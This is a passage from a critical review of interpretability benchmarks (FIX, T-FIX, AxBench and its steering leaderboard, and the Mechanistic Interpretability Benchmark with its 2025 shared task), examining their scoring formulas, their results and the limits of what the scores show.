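The surgery results also suggest a problem with the score. The highest score went to a single group containing the whole image, which is no use to a surgeon. This group can score well because its overlap with a labelled region equals the share of the image that the region covers. In the eight-pixel example, the whole image scores 0.5 because the liver takes up half of it. A method that outlined the gallbladder perfectly and proposed nothing else would score only 0.25. Jin and colleagues included the whole-image baseline but don't comment on its top score when they discuss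 the results.

On mass maps, the problem is instead that almost every entry scored about the same. All but one, including the random groups, scored between 0.548 and 0.559. The exception was CRAFT, a method for finding concepts, which scored 0.400. Again the formula explains much of this. Adding a pixel that is neither void nor cluster lowers a group's rating but gives that rating to one more pixel, and the two effects cancel out. A method that divides the whole map into groups that don't overlap can therefore improve its score only through purity. But clusters are rare. In an example from the paper, seven groups were each between 65% and 86% void and less than 5% cluster, so there was little mixing of the two left to remove. Even a perfect separation of voids from clusters would score well below 1, because much of the map is neither.

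"Poor alignment" is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. If two surgeons outlined the same organs, their outlines would differ somewhat, and scoring one surgeon's outlines against the other's would show how much room a method has to improve.

### Agreement with experts says little about the model

The formula for FIXScore uses only the groups and the input, not the model being explained. Quickshift and SAM therefore receive scores even though they divide up an X-ray without using the classifier that makes the diagnosis.

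Collapsed lung is one of the conditions in FIX's X-ray data, but the chest drains that some classifiers have detected instead aren't among its 14 labelled structures. A method that correctly outlined the drain would get almost no credit, because a thin tube overlaps very little with a lung, while one that outlined both lungs would score well even though the classifier relied on the tube. An auditor who chose a tool by its FIXScore could end up with one that fails to reveal this fault. FIXScore would therefore lack construct validity as a measure of whether an explanation is true.

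Jin and colleagues designed FIX for a narrower purpose, to test whether a method can find groups of features that experts find meaningful. Another method could then measure how much the model relies on each group. But looking only for experts' concepts is not enough if the concern is that the model relies on something no expert would consider.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, tackled the missing link by building a model that has to use its groups. Their system, from the same research group as FIX, selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the input's features. An existing neural network makes a separate prediction from each group, and the final answer is a weighted sum:

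prediction = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₘyₘ

Here yᵢ is the prediction from group i and cᵢ is its weight, so a reader can see how much each group contributed. On mass maps, You and colleagues measured how cleanly the groups matched voids or clusters. Their system scored 0.647, and the next best method 0.529. On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the predictions of matter density, and clusters 34.0%. These percentages show what the model used, which a FIXScore can't show.

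Restricting the network to groups raised its error rate from 9.7% to 26.7% in a test on everyday photographs. The explanations also apply only to the restricted version, so a hospital that already uses the original network would still not know how that network works.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a true explanation in a doctor's own vocabulary may not lead to a better decision. Jin and colleagues hope explanations will help radiologists decide when to trust a model, and they cite evidence that inaccurate AI assistants make radiologists' diagnoses worse. But they did not test whether doctors make better decisions with explanations that have high FIXScores than with ones that have low FIXScores.

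In a study of people making decisions with an AI system's help, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that showing the system's confidence did about as well as dedicated explanation methods. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) summarises the wider research as mixed, since explanations sometimes help people understand but can also add little or lead people to trust a system too much. Familiar explanations might make this excess trust worse, because a doctor who recognises the reasoning may be slower to question the answer.

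In a direct test, radiologists would diagnose patients with help from a model that is sometimes wrong. Some would see explanations with a high FIXScore, some would see explanations with a low score, and some would see only the model's confidence. If the first group didn't catch more of the model's mistakes than the other two, there would be little reason to optimise the score for this purpose.

*T-FIX* comes from the same research group and adapts the benchmark to explanations that language models write. It drops chest X-rays and adds two medical tasks, predicting cardiac arrest and sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). A language model breaks each explanation into claims, rejects those that the patient's data don't support, and compares the rest with expert criteria. Claims receive 1 for a full match with a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. An explanation with two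 full matches, one partial match and one unsupported claim scores 2.5 divided by 4, or 0.63.

Another language model drafted the criteria from the research literature, and ten experts revised the draft, leaving about 90% of it unchanged. They may have kept so much because the draft was good. But it is also easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what is missing from it, so the criteria may differ from those the experts would have written themselves.

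Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on 100 examples per task. On sepsis, average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 0.64 to 0.90 on politeness. The researchers found no consistent relationship between these scores and the accuracy of the models' answers. A doctor therefore shouldn't treat expert-sounding reasoning as a sign that the prediction is correct. The researchers leave to future work how such explanations affect practitioners' decisions.

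### Few signs of a competition

Jin and colleagues wanted FIX to guide the development of new methods, and they released the data, code and trained models for competitors to use. They ask competitors not to train on FIXScore, but the formulas are public, so in the settings without labels, compliance depends largely on trust.

There is little sign that other laboratories tried to improve on FIX's scores. The clearest successor, *T-FIX*, comes from the same group and covers a different kind of explanation. You and colleagues report their main results as purity and overlap with labels instead of FIXScore. Other researchers may well have used the datasets, but FIX doesn't seem to have prompted the kind of competition that the Netflix Prize did. One likely reason is that a good score is hard to turn into a claim anyone cares about. A method that beat SAM on the surgery images could still score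 lower than using the whole image, and even a method that beat both would not have been shown to help surgeons.

SAGES, an American society of surgeons, has organised its own challenge around the critical view of safety. According to its *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025), laboratories had been developing AI models for this task without a common definition, data source or benchmark. Their labels were inconsistent and often came from few annotators or from non-experts. The society therefore set out to create a dataset with expert labels validated across the world. The challenge tests whether AI can recognise the critical view, which is clearly useful for surgeons to know, rather than whether an explanation is good.

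## AxBench and the contest over steering language models

A developer may want a language model to bring a chosen concept into its answers without making the answers worse, for instance so that a tutoring program draws its examples from football, or may want to detect when a concept appears in a text. Researchers had proposed SAEs, probes, steering vectors and other methods for these tasks, often based on case studies. In a famous 2024 example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. But the field had no benchmark for comparing the methods directly.

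Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, supplied one in January 2025. Unlike FIX, it soon attracted rivals.

### Concepts, texts and scores

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A language model had given each SAE feature a short label, such as "terms related to apple trees", based on the texts that activated it. Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model (2B), and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model (9B). They also released a larger set of about 16,000 concepts.

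GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the example texts. For each concept, the training data contain 72 responses that express it and 72 that don't. Expert labels were too expensive for most of FIX, but these texts cost less than a cent per concept, according to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository. Later researchers could reuse the texts for free, and *MetaSteer* (2026) still does.

For detection, each method gives every text a score for how strongly the concept is present. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC:

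AUROC = P(a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so a detector can score well and still raise mostly false alarms when the concept is rare. The repository therefore includes a second test, in which 100 texts lack the concept for every one that contains it.

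For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests, while the method pushes it towards the concept. Most of the methods add a vector to the activations:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The number α sets the steering strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a feature for hair while a model continued the words "She saw". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance and didn't mention hair. At a well-chosen strength, it described a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it only repeated "hair". AxBench uses ten instructions per concept, five to choose the strength and five to test it.

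GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any rating is 0:

steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An ordinary average would give 1.67 and 1.33, so a method that ignored the user could still score 1.33 by mentioning the concept fluently.

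Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, publish examples of both kinds. A model steered towards alcohol correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned against excessive drinking. It received 1 for fluency and 2 each for concept and instruction, so it scored 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked to suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but recommended the sights of Beijing. It received full marks for the concept but none for the instruction, so it scored 0. Few users would want either response, although the first did answer the question.

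Because the ratings are whole numbers, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average below 1 therefore means some answers were rated 0 on at least one criterion, and an average of 0.165 means at least 83% were.

### Simple methods came out ahead

The table shows AxBench's original results. DiffMean, short for difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. LoReFT finetunes a model by training small edits to its activations. SAE-A uses the example texts to choose the SAE feature that best detects each concept, while plain SAE relies on the existing label. The layer matters for prompting only because each layer has its own list of concepts.

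| Method | Detection, average AUROC | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
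| Probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting steered the 9B model far better than the other methods did. LoRA, a kind of finetuning that trains small additions to a model's weights, scored about 0.6 on that model. On the 2B model, prompting was about level with LoReFT, and at least 27% of the prompted answers scored 0. The SAEs were not competitive, although every concept in the test came from an SAE feature.

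ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept. It trains the direction so that adding it makes the model more likely to write the example responses that contain the concept. ReFT-r1 was by far the best of the original methods that steer with a single vector, and was among the best detectors. But unlike an SAE, it needs example texts for each new concept.

Detection performance was a poor guide to steering performance. The probe was nearly the best at detection and the worst at steering. Arad and colleagues suggest an explanation for SAEs. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. One feature in their study was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". Few features in their sample scored highly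 in both roles. This may be why choosing features by detection raised the SAEs' AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving their steering.

The detection test also has a weakness, because a method can score well without using the model's activations. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* includes a bag-of-words baseline, which only counts the words in a text, and it scored 0.914, close to the best methods. Apparently the example texts often contain words that reveal the concept, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model. The leaderboard lists no later entries for detection, and the top four methods are within 0.013 of each other.

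### The methods that followed

Anyone can propose an entry for the leaderboards. The data and code are public and competitors run the tests themselves, so unlike DARPA's speech programme, AxBench has no hidden test data or independent evaluator. By April 2026 the steering leaderboard included four later methods, two of them tested only on the 9B model. The leaderboard ranks each method by its average over the settings it was tested on, even though some settings are harder than others. The next table compares each method with older ones on the same settings.

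| Later method | Settings | Its score | Original SAE | ReFT-r1 | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | Layer 20 of 2B and 9B | 0.917 | 0.171 | 0.570 | 0.903 |
| RePS | All four | 0.720 | 0.165 | 0.543 | 0.894 |
| SAE with filtered features | Both layers of 9B | 0.508 | 0.166 | 0.516 | 1.074 |
| SAELogits | Layer 31 of 9B | 0.351 | 0.140 | 0.401 | 1.072 |

Members of the AxBench team developed RePS, which they describe in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. RePS beat prompting in one setting, layer 10 of the 2B model.

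Much of the gain over ReFT-r1 didn't depend on this new training objective. The researchers also trained a steering vector with the older objective, but searched thoroughly for good settings and varied the vector's strength during training. It averaged 0.650, which accounts for about three fifths of the improvement from 0.543 to 0.720. Liao and colleagues had reported a similar effect of tuning in image recognition.

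In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), a team that also overlaps with AxBench's, trained a second language model to produce the steering vectors. It reads a description of the concept and the first model's activations on the user's request, then outputs a vector for that request. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it matched prompting on concepts it had seen. On new ones it scored 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. It still beat ReFT-r1 vectors that had been trained on the test concepts. But HyperSteer's vectors are harder to explain than a difference between two averages, because they come from a network that is itself a trimmed copy of the model it steers, and the steering score doesn't measure how easily a vector can be explained.

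Arad and colleagues tried to improve steering with SAEs by keeping only the output features. They gave each feature an output score by amplifying it while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measuring how much this raised the probability of the words associated with the feature. After they dropped features with a low output score, the average steering score on the 9B model rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's results.

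The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's SAE test without it, they got 0.293 and 0.387 instead of 0.191 and 0.140. At layer 31, this difference is three quarters of the total gain. They suggest that their results differed because Wu and colleagues hadn't released the exact instructions they sampled, or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Either way, small differences between scores from different laboratories mean little. When the filter removes a feature, it also removes the corresponding concept, so the filtered averages cover only concepts that have a strong output feature, while ReFT-r1's scores cover all 500.

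*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the test protocol can change a score. LoRA scored 0.914 in its tests on the 2B model, which used shorter answers and different instructions, compared with 0.641 in AxBench's results for layer 20. The paper warns against comparing its numbers with the leaderboard and instead compares two methods under its own protocol.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs studied prompting, the winning method on AxBench, by comparing a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt strongly affected some tokens and had almost no effect on others, whereas a typical steering vector acts on all tokens with equal strength. They therefore trained a method to imitate the prompt by estimating from each token's activations how strongly to steer. They report that it outperforms existing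 activation steering and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. It may surpass the prompts it imitates because the training examples can leave out cases in which the prompt failed.

### The partial rebuttal of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They suspected that the labels were at fault, so they used tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, instead of descriptions written by a language model. Someone asking about baseball, for example, might tag the post "baseball" and "mlb".

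For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored every pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, they kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

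They repeated this for 11 forums, on topics from cooking to law, and two layers of the 9B model. They then chose a steering strength for each pair and ran AxBench's steering test. On several forums the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs outperform "simple baselines" doesn't hold for prompting, the simplest baseline.

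As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and these scored about as low as in AxBench. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of features and labels, not from other differences in the set-up. AxBench chose a steering strength for each concept, not a single strength for all features as Jørgensen and Hansen state. Their own choice of strength was probably more reliable, because they had 20 instructions per feature instead of ten.

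The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical machine-written description, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't explain the SAEs' whole improvement, because the SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, which wouldn't have happened if both had only benefited from easier labels. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show what LoRA would have scored.

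Another difference is that AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched an SAE with about 131,000 features for the ones that best matched a tag, and tested those. A developer who wants football examples also starts with a concept, and can use an SAE only if one of the matches is a good football feature. SAE-A had already used labelled examples to choose a feature for each of AxBench's concepts, but its steering scores stayed low.

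The rebuttal mostly changes what is being compared. AxBench's result still holds for someone who has a concept in mind and relies on the automatic labels. The rebuttal undermines the broader conclusion, which many readers could have drawn, that SAE features are bad at steering in general. Some are good at it, and a researcher with labelled data can find them. But the main attraction of an SAE was that it didn't need labelled data. With tagged posts, a researcher could also compute a difference in means for each tag or train ReFT-r1 on the posts. Running all these methods on the same tags, and scoring the SAE 0 whenever it has no matching feature, would settle much of the dispute. The rebuttal's result may also be specific to Gemma, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs.

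### How close the test is to real use

AxBench uses random concepts, which prevents researchers from picking examples that suit their method. But the concepts were not chosen to meet users' needs, and a developer rarely needs a model to mention apple trees while answering an unrelated question. Sun and colleagues name the narrow range of concepts and the quality of the labels as limitations of their study, and suggest collecting concepts from people. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies AxBench's three ratings to a more practical task, writing text for different levels of learning, from remembering facts to creating something new. All the methods in that paper did badly at the "remember" level, where the model has to avoid its usual elaboration.

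In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the example responses and the steering prompts, and then judges the answers. It might favour text that resembles its own, which would help prompting and the methods trained on its examples, though nobody has shown that it does. Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in its judging. A model steered towards "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and one steered towards "Spain" wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but the trial found no clear bias towards any method.

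The original models were small, which should help the alternatives to prompting, because small models are worse at following instructions. The RePS researchers later tested 100 concepts on two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Prompting was still clearly ahead, scoring 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 for RePS vectors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 9B model's because, although the 100 concepts came from the 500 for layer 20 of that model, the answers could be six times as long.

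*On representation steering*, a post by AxBench's lead author (Wu, 2025), rejects the common argument that steering vectors are worth using because they need less computation than prompts. In a typical model with 7 billion parameters, a 400-token steering prompt adds about 1.6% to the computation when the whole text is 512 tokens long, and 0.06% when it is 16,384. A steering vector adds even less, but it takes extra work to train and install. Wu also judged in July 2025 that the methods published since AxBench were promising but not breakthroughs.

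Resistance to attack is a better reason to use steering. A developer may want a model never to mention something, even when a user tries to make it. The RePS paper tested this with 20 rules and with requests designed to override the developer's instructions. It replaced the concept rating with 2 minus that rating, so a higher score means better suppression. On the 12-billion model, RePS scored 0.870, compared with 0.427 for a prompt placed before the user's request and 0.171 for one placed after it. On the 27-billion model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. Larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Steering was less consistent on the smaller models, where it beat the best prompt at one of the two layers tested and lost at the other. Without an attack, prompting was better than steering at suppressing concepts too.

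Even then, only people who can change the model's activations can use steering this way, which rules out most customers of commercial models. AxBench's leaderboard also doesn't measure resistance to attack. A team trying to improve its score there is competing with prompting at adding concepts to a model's output for a cooperative user, which developers train models to do when prompted.

Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They see its value in research, as a check on feature labels. If a feature is labeled "baseball" and amplifying it makes the model write about baseball, the label describes something the feature does, not just a coincidence in the texts used to label it.

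## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 shared task

AxBench scores a method by what it makes a model write. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causes inside a model, study how the model arrives at its answers. They ask which components cause a behaviour and where the model stores a concept that it uses to reach an answer. A developer who wants to repair one fault without disturbing the rest of a model would want to know both. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has a track for each question.

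Earlier circuit studies mostly covered one or two tasks and one or two models. Researchers often judged a new method by how much its circuit overlapped with a published one, which works only if the published circuit is correct. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov preferred to test whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that the model behaves the same on the task after researchers disable every connection outside the circuit. MIB's circuit track builds on this idea.

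### Tasks with matched inputs

MIB has four main tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The arithmetic task uses addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The multiple-choice task states an object's colour and then asks for it, so the model needs no outside knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of school science questions with four options. Researchers had already studied the first two tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because almost nobody had studied them, which would give methods tuned to familiar examples less of an advantage.

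The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The circuit track uses 11 combinations of model and task. It omits combinations in which the model lacks the skill, because looking for the skill's mechanism there would have little point. GPT-2, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

Each input comes with counterfactual inputs, which differ from it in a controlled way. For example, if a question states that a box is brown and lists "white" as option C and "brown" as option D, a counterfactual swaps the two options, so the correct answer changes from D to C. In activation patching, researchers run the model on both versions, then rerun it on the original while replacing the activations of some components with those from the counterfactual run. The replacement activations are values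 the model actually produces on another input, unlike activations that researchers set to zero or alter with noise.

Unlike AxBench, MIB has a private test set. Competitors upload their circuits, and MIB's system scores them on examples that competitors can't see. The private IOI examples also use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The private sets range from 50 examples for the multiple-choice task to 1,188 for the easier set of ARC questions.

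### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB treats a model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the edges are the connections between components. A circuit C is a selection of edges from the full model N. To test it, MIB patches everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations and measures m, the gap between the model's raw scores for the original answer and the counterfactual answer. Faithfulness puts this gap on a common scale:

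f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. In the question about the box, suppose the full model scores D 4 points higher than C, so m(N) = 4. With every component patched, the model scores C 2 points higher than D, so m(∅) = −2. A circuit with m = 2.5 has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so it recovers three quarters of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model. A circuit with m = 7 has a faithfulness of 9 / 6 = 1.5.

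A circuit can score higher than the whole model because some of the model's components make the correct answer less likely. In GPT-2, for instance, researchers found attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. A circuit without these heads favours that name more strongly than GPT-2 does.

Researchers disagreed about whether this makes a circuit better, so Mueller and colleagues defined two metrics. Both cover circuits of many sizes, so that a method doesn't win through a lucky choice of size. If C_k is the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep at most a share k of the edges, then

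integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. At a given size, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 adds more to CPR than one with 0.75, but its CMD is worse because it is 0.5 away from the full model's behaviour rather than 0.25. A method can still do well on both metrics because it may build a different circuit for each. It usually keeps the edges with the highest importance scores for CPR, and those with the largest scores, positive or negative, for CMD.

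CPR is useful for finding the parts of a model that promote a behaviour, such as when a developer is trying to strengthen a skill. CMD is useful for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. An auditor investigating a harmful behaviour would want to know about a component that suppresses it, but leaving that component out of a circuit can raise the circuit's CPR.

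CPR also has no upper limit. The best of MIB's own baselines scored 3.20 for Gemma on IOI, which means that its circuits recovered, on average, more than three times the full model's effect. These circuits therefore describe Gemma's normal behavior poorly.

Both metrics depend mostly on large circuits. MIB tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the results with straight lines to estimate the area. The six smallest sizes, all 5% of the edges or fewer, are so close together that they have about 7% of the weight between them, while the circuit with half the edges has 40%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, about what random circuits got. Researchers usually want a circuit small enough for a person to study, and a good score on either metric is weak evidence that a method finds one.

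### Fast approximations did best on circuits

The direct way to find important edges is to patch each one separately and measure the change in m. This requires a separate run of the model for every edge, which takes too long on the larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients:

estimated effect of an edge = (original activation − counterfactual activation) × slope of m

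The activations come from the component that sends the information, and the slope measures how m responds to small changes in the next component's input. But the slope can change between the two activations, which makes the estimate inaccurate. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points in between. MIB tested two variants of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs, which interpolates between the two inputs, had the best average on both metrics. For Qwen on IOI, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for random circuits.

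Patching each edge directly did well on GPT-2 but had a CMD of 0.49 for Qwen on IOI, far worse than the approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Direct patching also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

High faithfulness doesn't prove that a method has found the right edges. To test whether methods find the right edges, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model with a known circuit for IOI, following InterpBench, an earlier benchmark of models trained to contain known circuits. They then used AUROC to measure how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest.

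| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar activations instead of causal effects, tied with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit even though its CMD was poor. Patching each edge, which had the lowest CMD on GPT-2, did worse than random on the known circuit. Results from one small, artificially trained model aren't enough to show which ranking to trust, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat CMD as a measure of whether a method finds the true mechanism.

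### Where a model stores a concept

The second track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, such as carrying the one in addition. A competitor submits a location in the activations that supposedly stores the carry. MIB then runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the contents of that location with those from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis and the location are both correct, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer, except on IOI, where MIB measures the error in predicted raw scores.

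This track also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that now supplies one of the scores in SAEBench. RAVEL tests whether a method can separate facts about a city. For example, using the method to replace the continent of Paris should change the model's answer about the continent but not about the language.

The table shows average scores across layers for three of the concepts. "Option position" is the correct answer's place in the list of options.

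| Method | Option position, Gemma | Continent, Llama | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Individual neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 62 | 37 |
| SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at the location | 44 | 53 | 35 |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it learns directions in the activations that make the swaps work on the training data. Neurons, principal components and SAE features are fixed before the test, so a method that uses them can only learn which ones to swap. SAE features did no better than neurons, which here are the individual numbers in the activations, even though SAEs are supposed to improve on them.

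Mueller and colleagues point out that this agrees with AxBench. Although the two benchmarks share some authors, they measure very different things, which makes the agreement more convincing. The strongest case for SAEs is in finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, and neither benchmark tests this. MIB only covers concepts that researchers have already proposed.

A low score on this track can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong, because no sound method could score well at locating a variable that the model doesn't use. No method did better than chance at locating the carry in Gemma, and the results for Llama were weak. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect.

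### The entries of 2025

In November 2025, seven months after MIB appeared, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models held a shared task based on it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods for circuits and one team entered two methods for causal variables. (Arad also led the study of SAE output features that followed AxBench.)

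*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from three versions of EAP. Its sequential ensemble starts edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges can be removed, from EAP-IG scores. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges were chosen from them. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and found that 9.1% of the edges for GPT-2 on IOI switched between helping and hurting the correct answer. They filtered out such unstable edges, reserved a minimum share of the circuit for helpful edges, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimiser that searches for the best complete set.

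In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, the third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored whole paths from the model's input to its output. An edge can belong to many paths, so patching it affects all of them. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), instead removes or replaces the effect of a single path.

These are the CPR scores on the private test set for the three combinations that all the teams entered:

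| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The hybrid ensemble had the highest average CPR, at 1.83 compared with 1.59 for the baseline. Most of the gain came from GPT-2. On the multiple-choice task, which had a test set of 50 questions, the ensemble led by only 0.04. In Mondorf and colleagues' own results, its average CMD was 0.03, the same as the baseline's. The ensemble's circuits therefore favoured the correct answer more strongly than the baseline's but did not resemble the model more closely.

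Arad and colleagues report that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their tables show several exceptions. The parallel ensemble scored well below the baseline on the multiple-choice task. Edge selection had a worse CMD than EAP-IG-inputs for Llama on that task, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. The captions also describe the baseline scores as private test set results, but the scores match MIB's results on the public test set. As a result, edge selection appears to beat the baseline's CPR for Qwen on IOI, by 1.71 to 1.63, although the baseline's private score was 1.73.

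IPE's results on Qwen are the clearest example of a failure that a case study of GPT-2 alone would have missed. Brunello and colleagues report that IPE recovered the published IOI circuit in GPT-2, and its CPR there was higher than the baseline's. On the same task in Qwen, its CPR was barely above that of random circuits and its CMD was 0.57, compared with 0.02 for the baseline.

A negative result may be the most useful one for later research. Nikankin and colleagues' optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total importance scores than the step-by-step method did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. This suggests that the importance scores are the weak point, and that better ways of selecting edges won't help much until the scores improve.

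The entries were also incomplete. The ensemble and IPE teams submitted results only for GPT-2 and Qwen, the two smallest models, which covered three of the 11 combinations. The edge-selection team covered nine, leaving out Llama on both sets of science questions. No entry has a score on the model with the known circuit, so it is unclear whether the gains in CPR came from finding more of the right edges. Arad and colleagues caution that the missing results may reflect limited memory or time before the deadline rather than a flaw in the methods.

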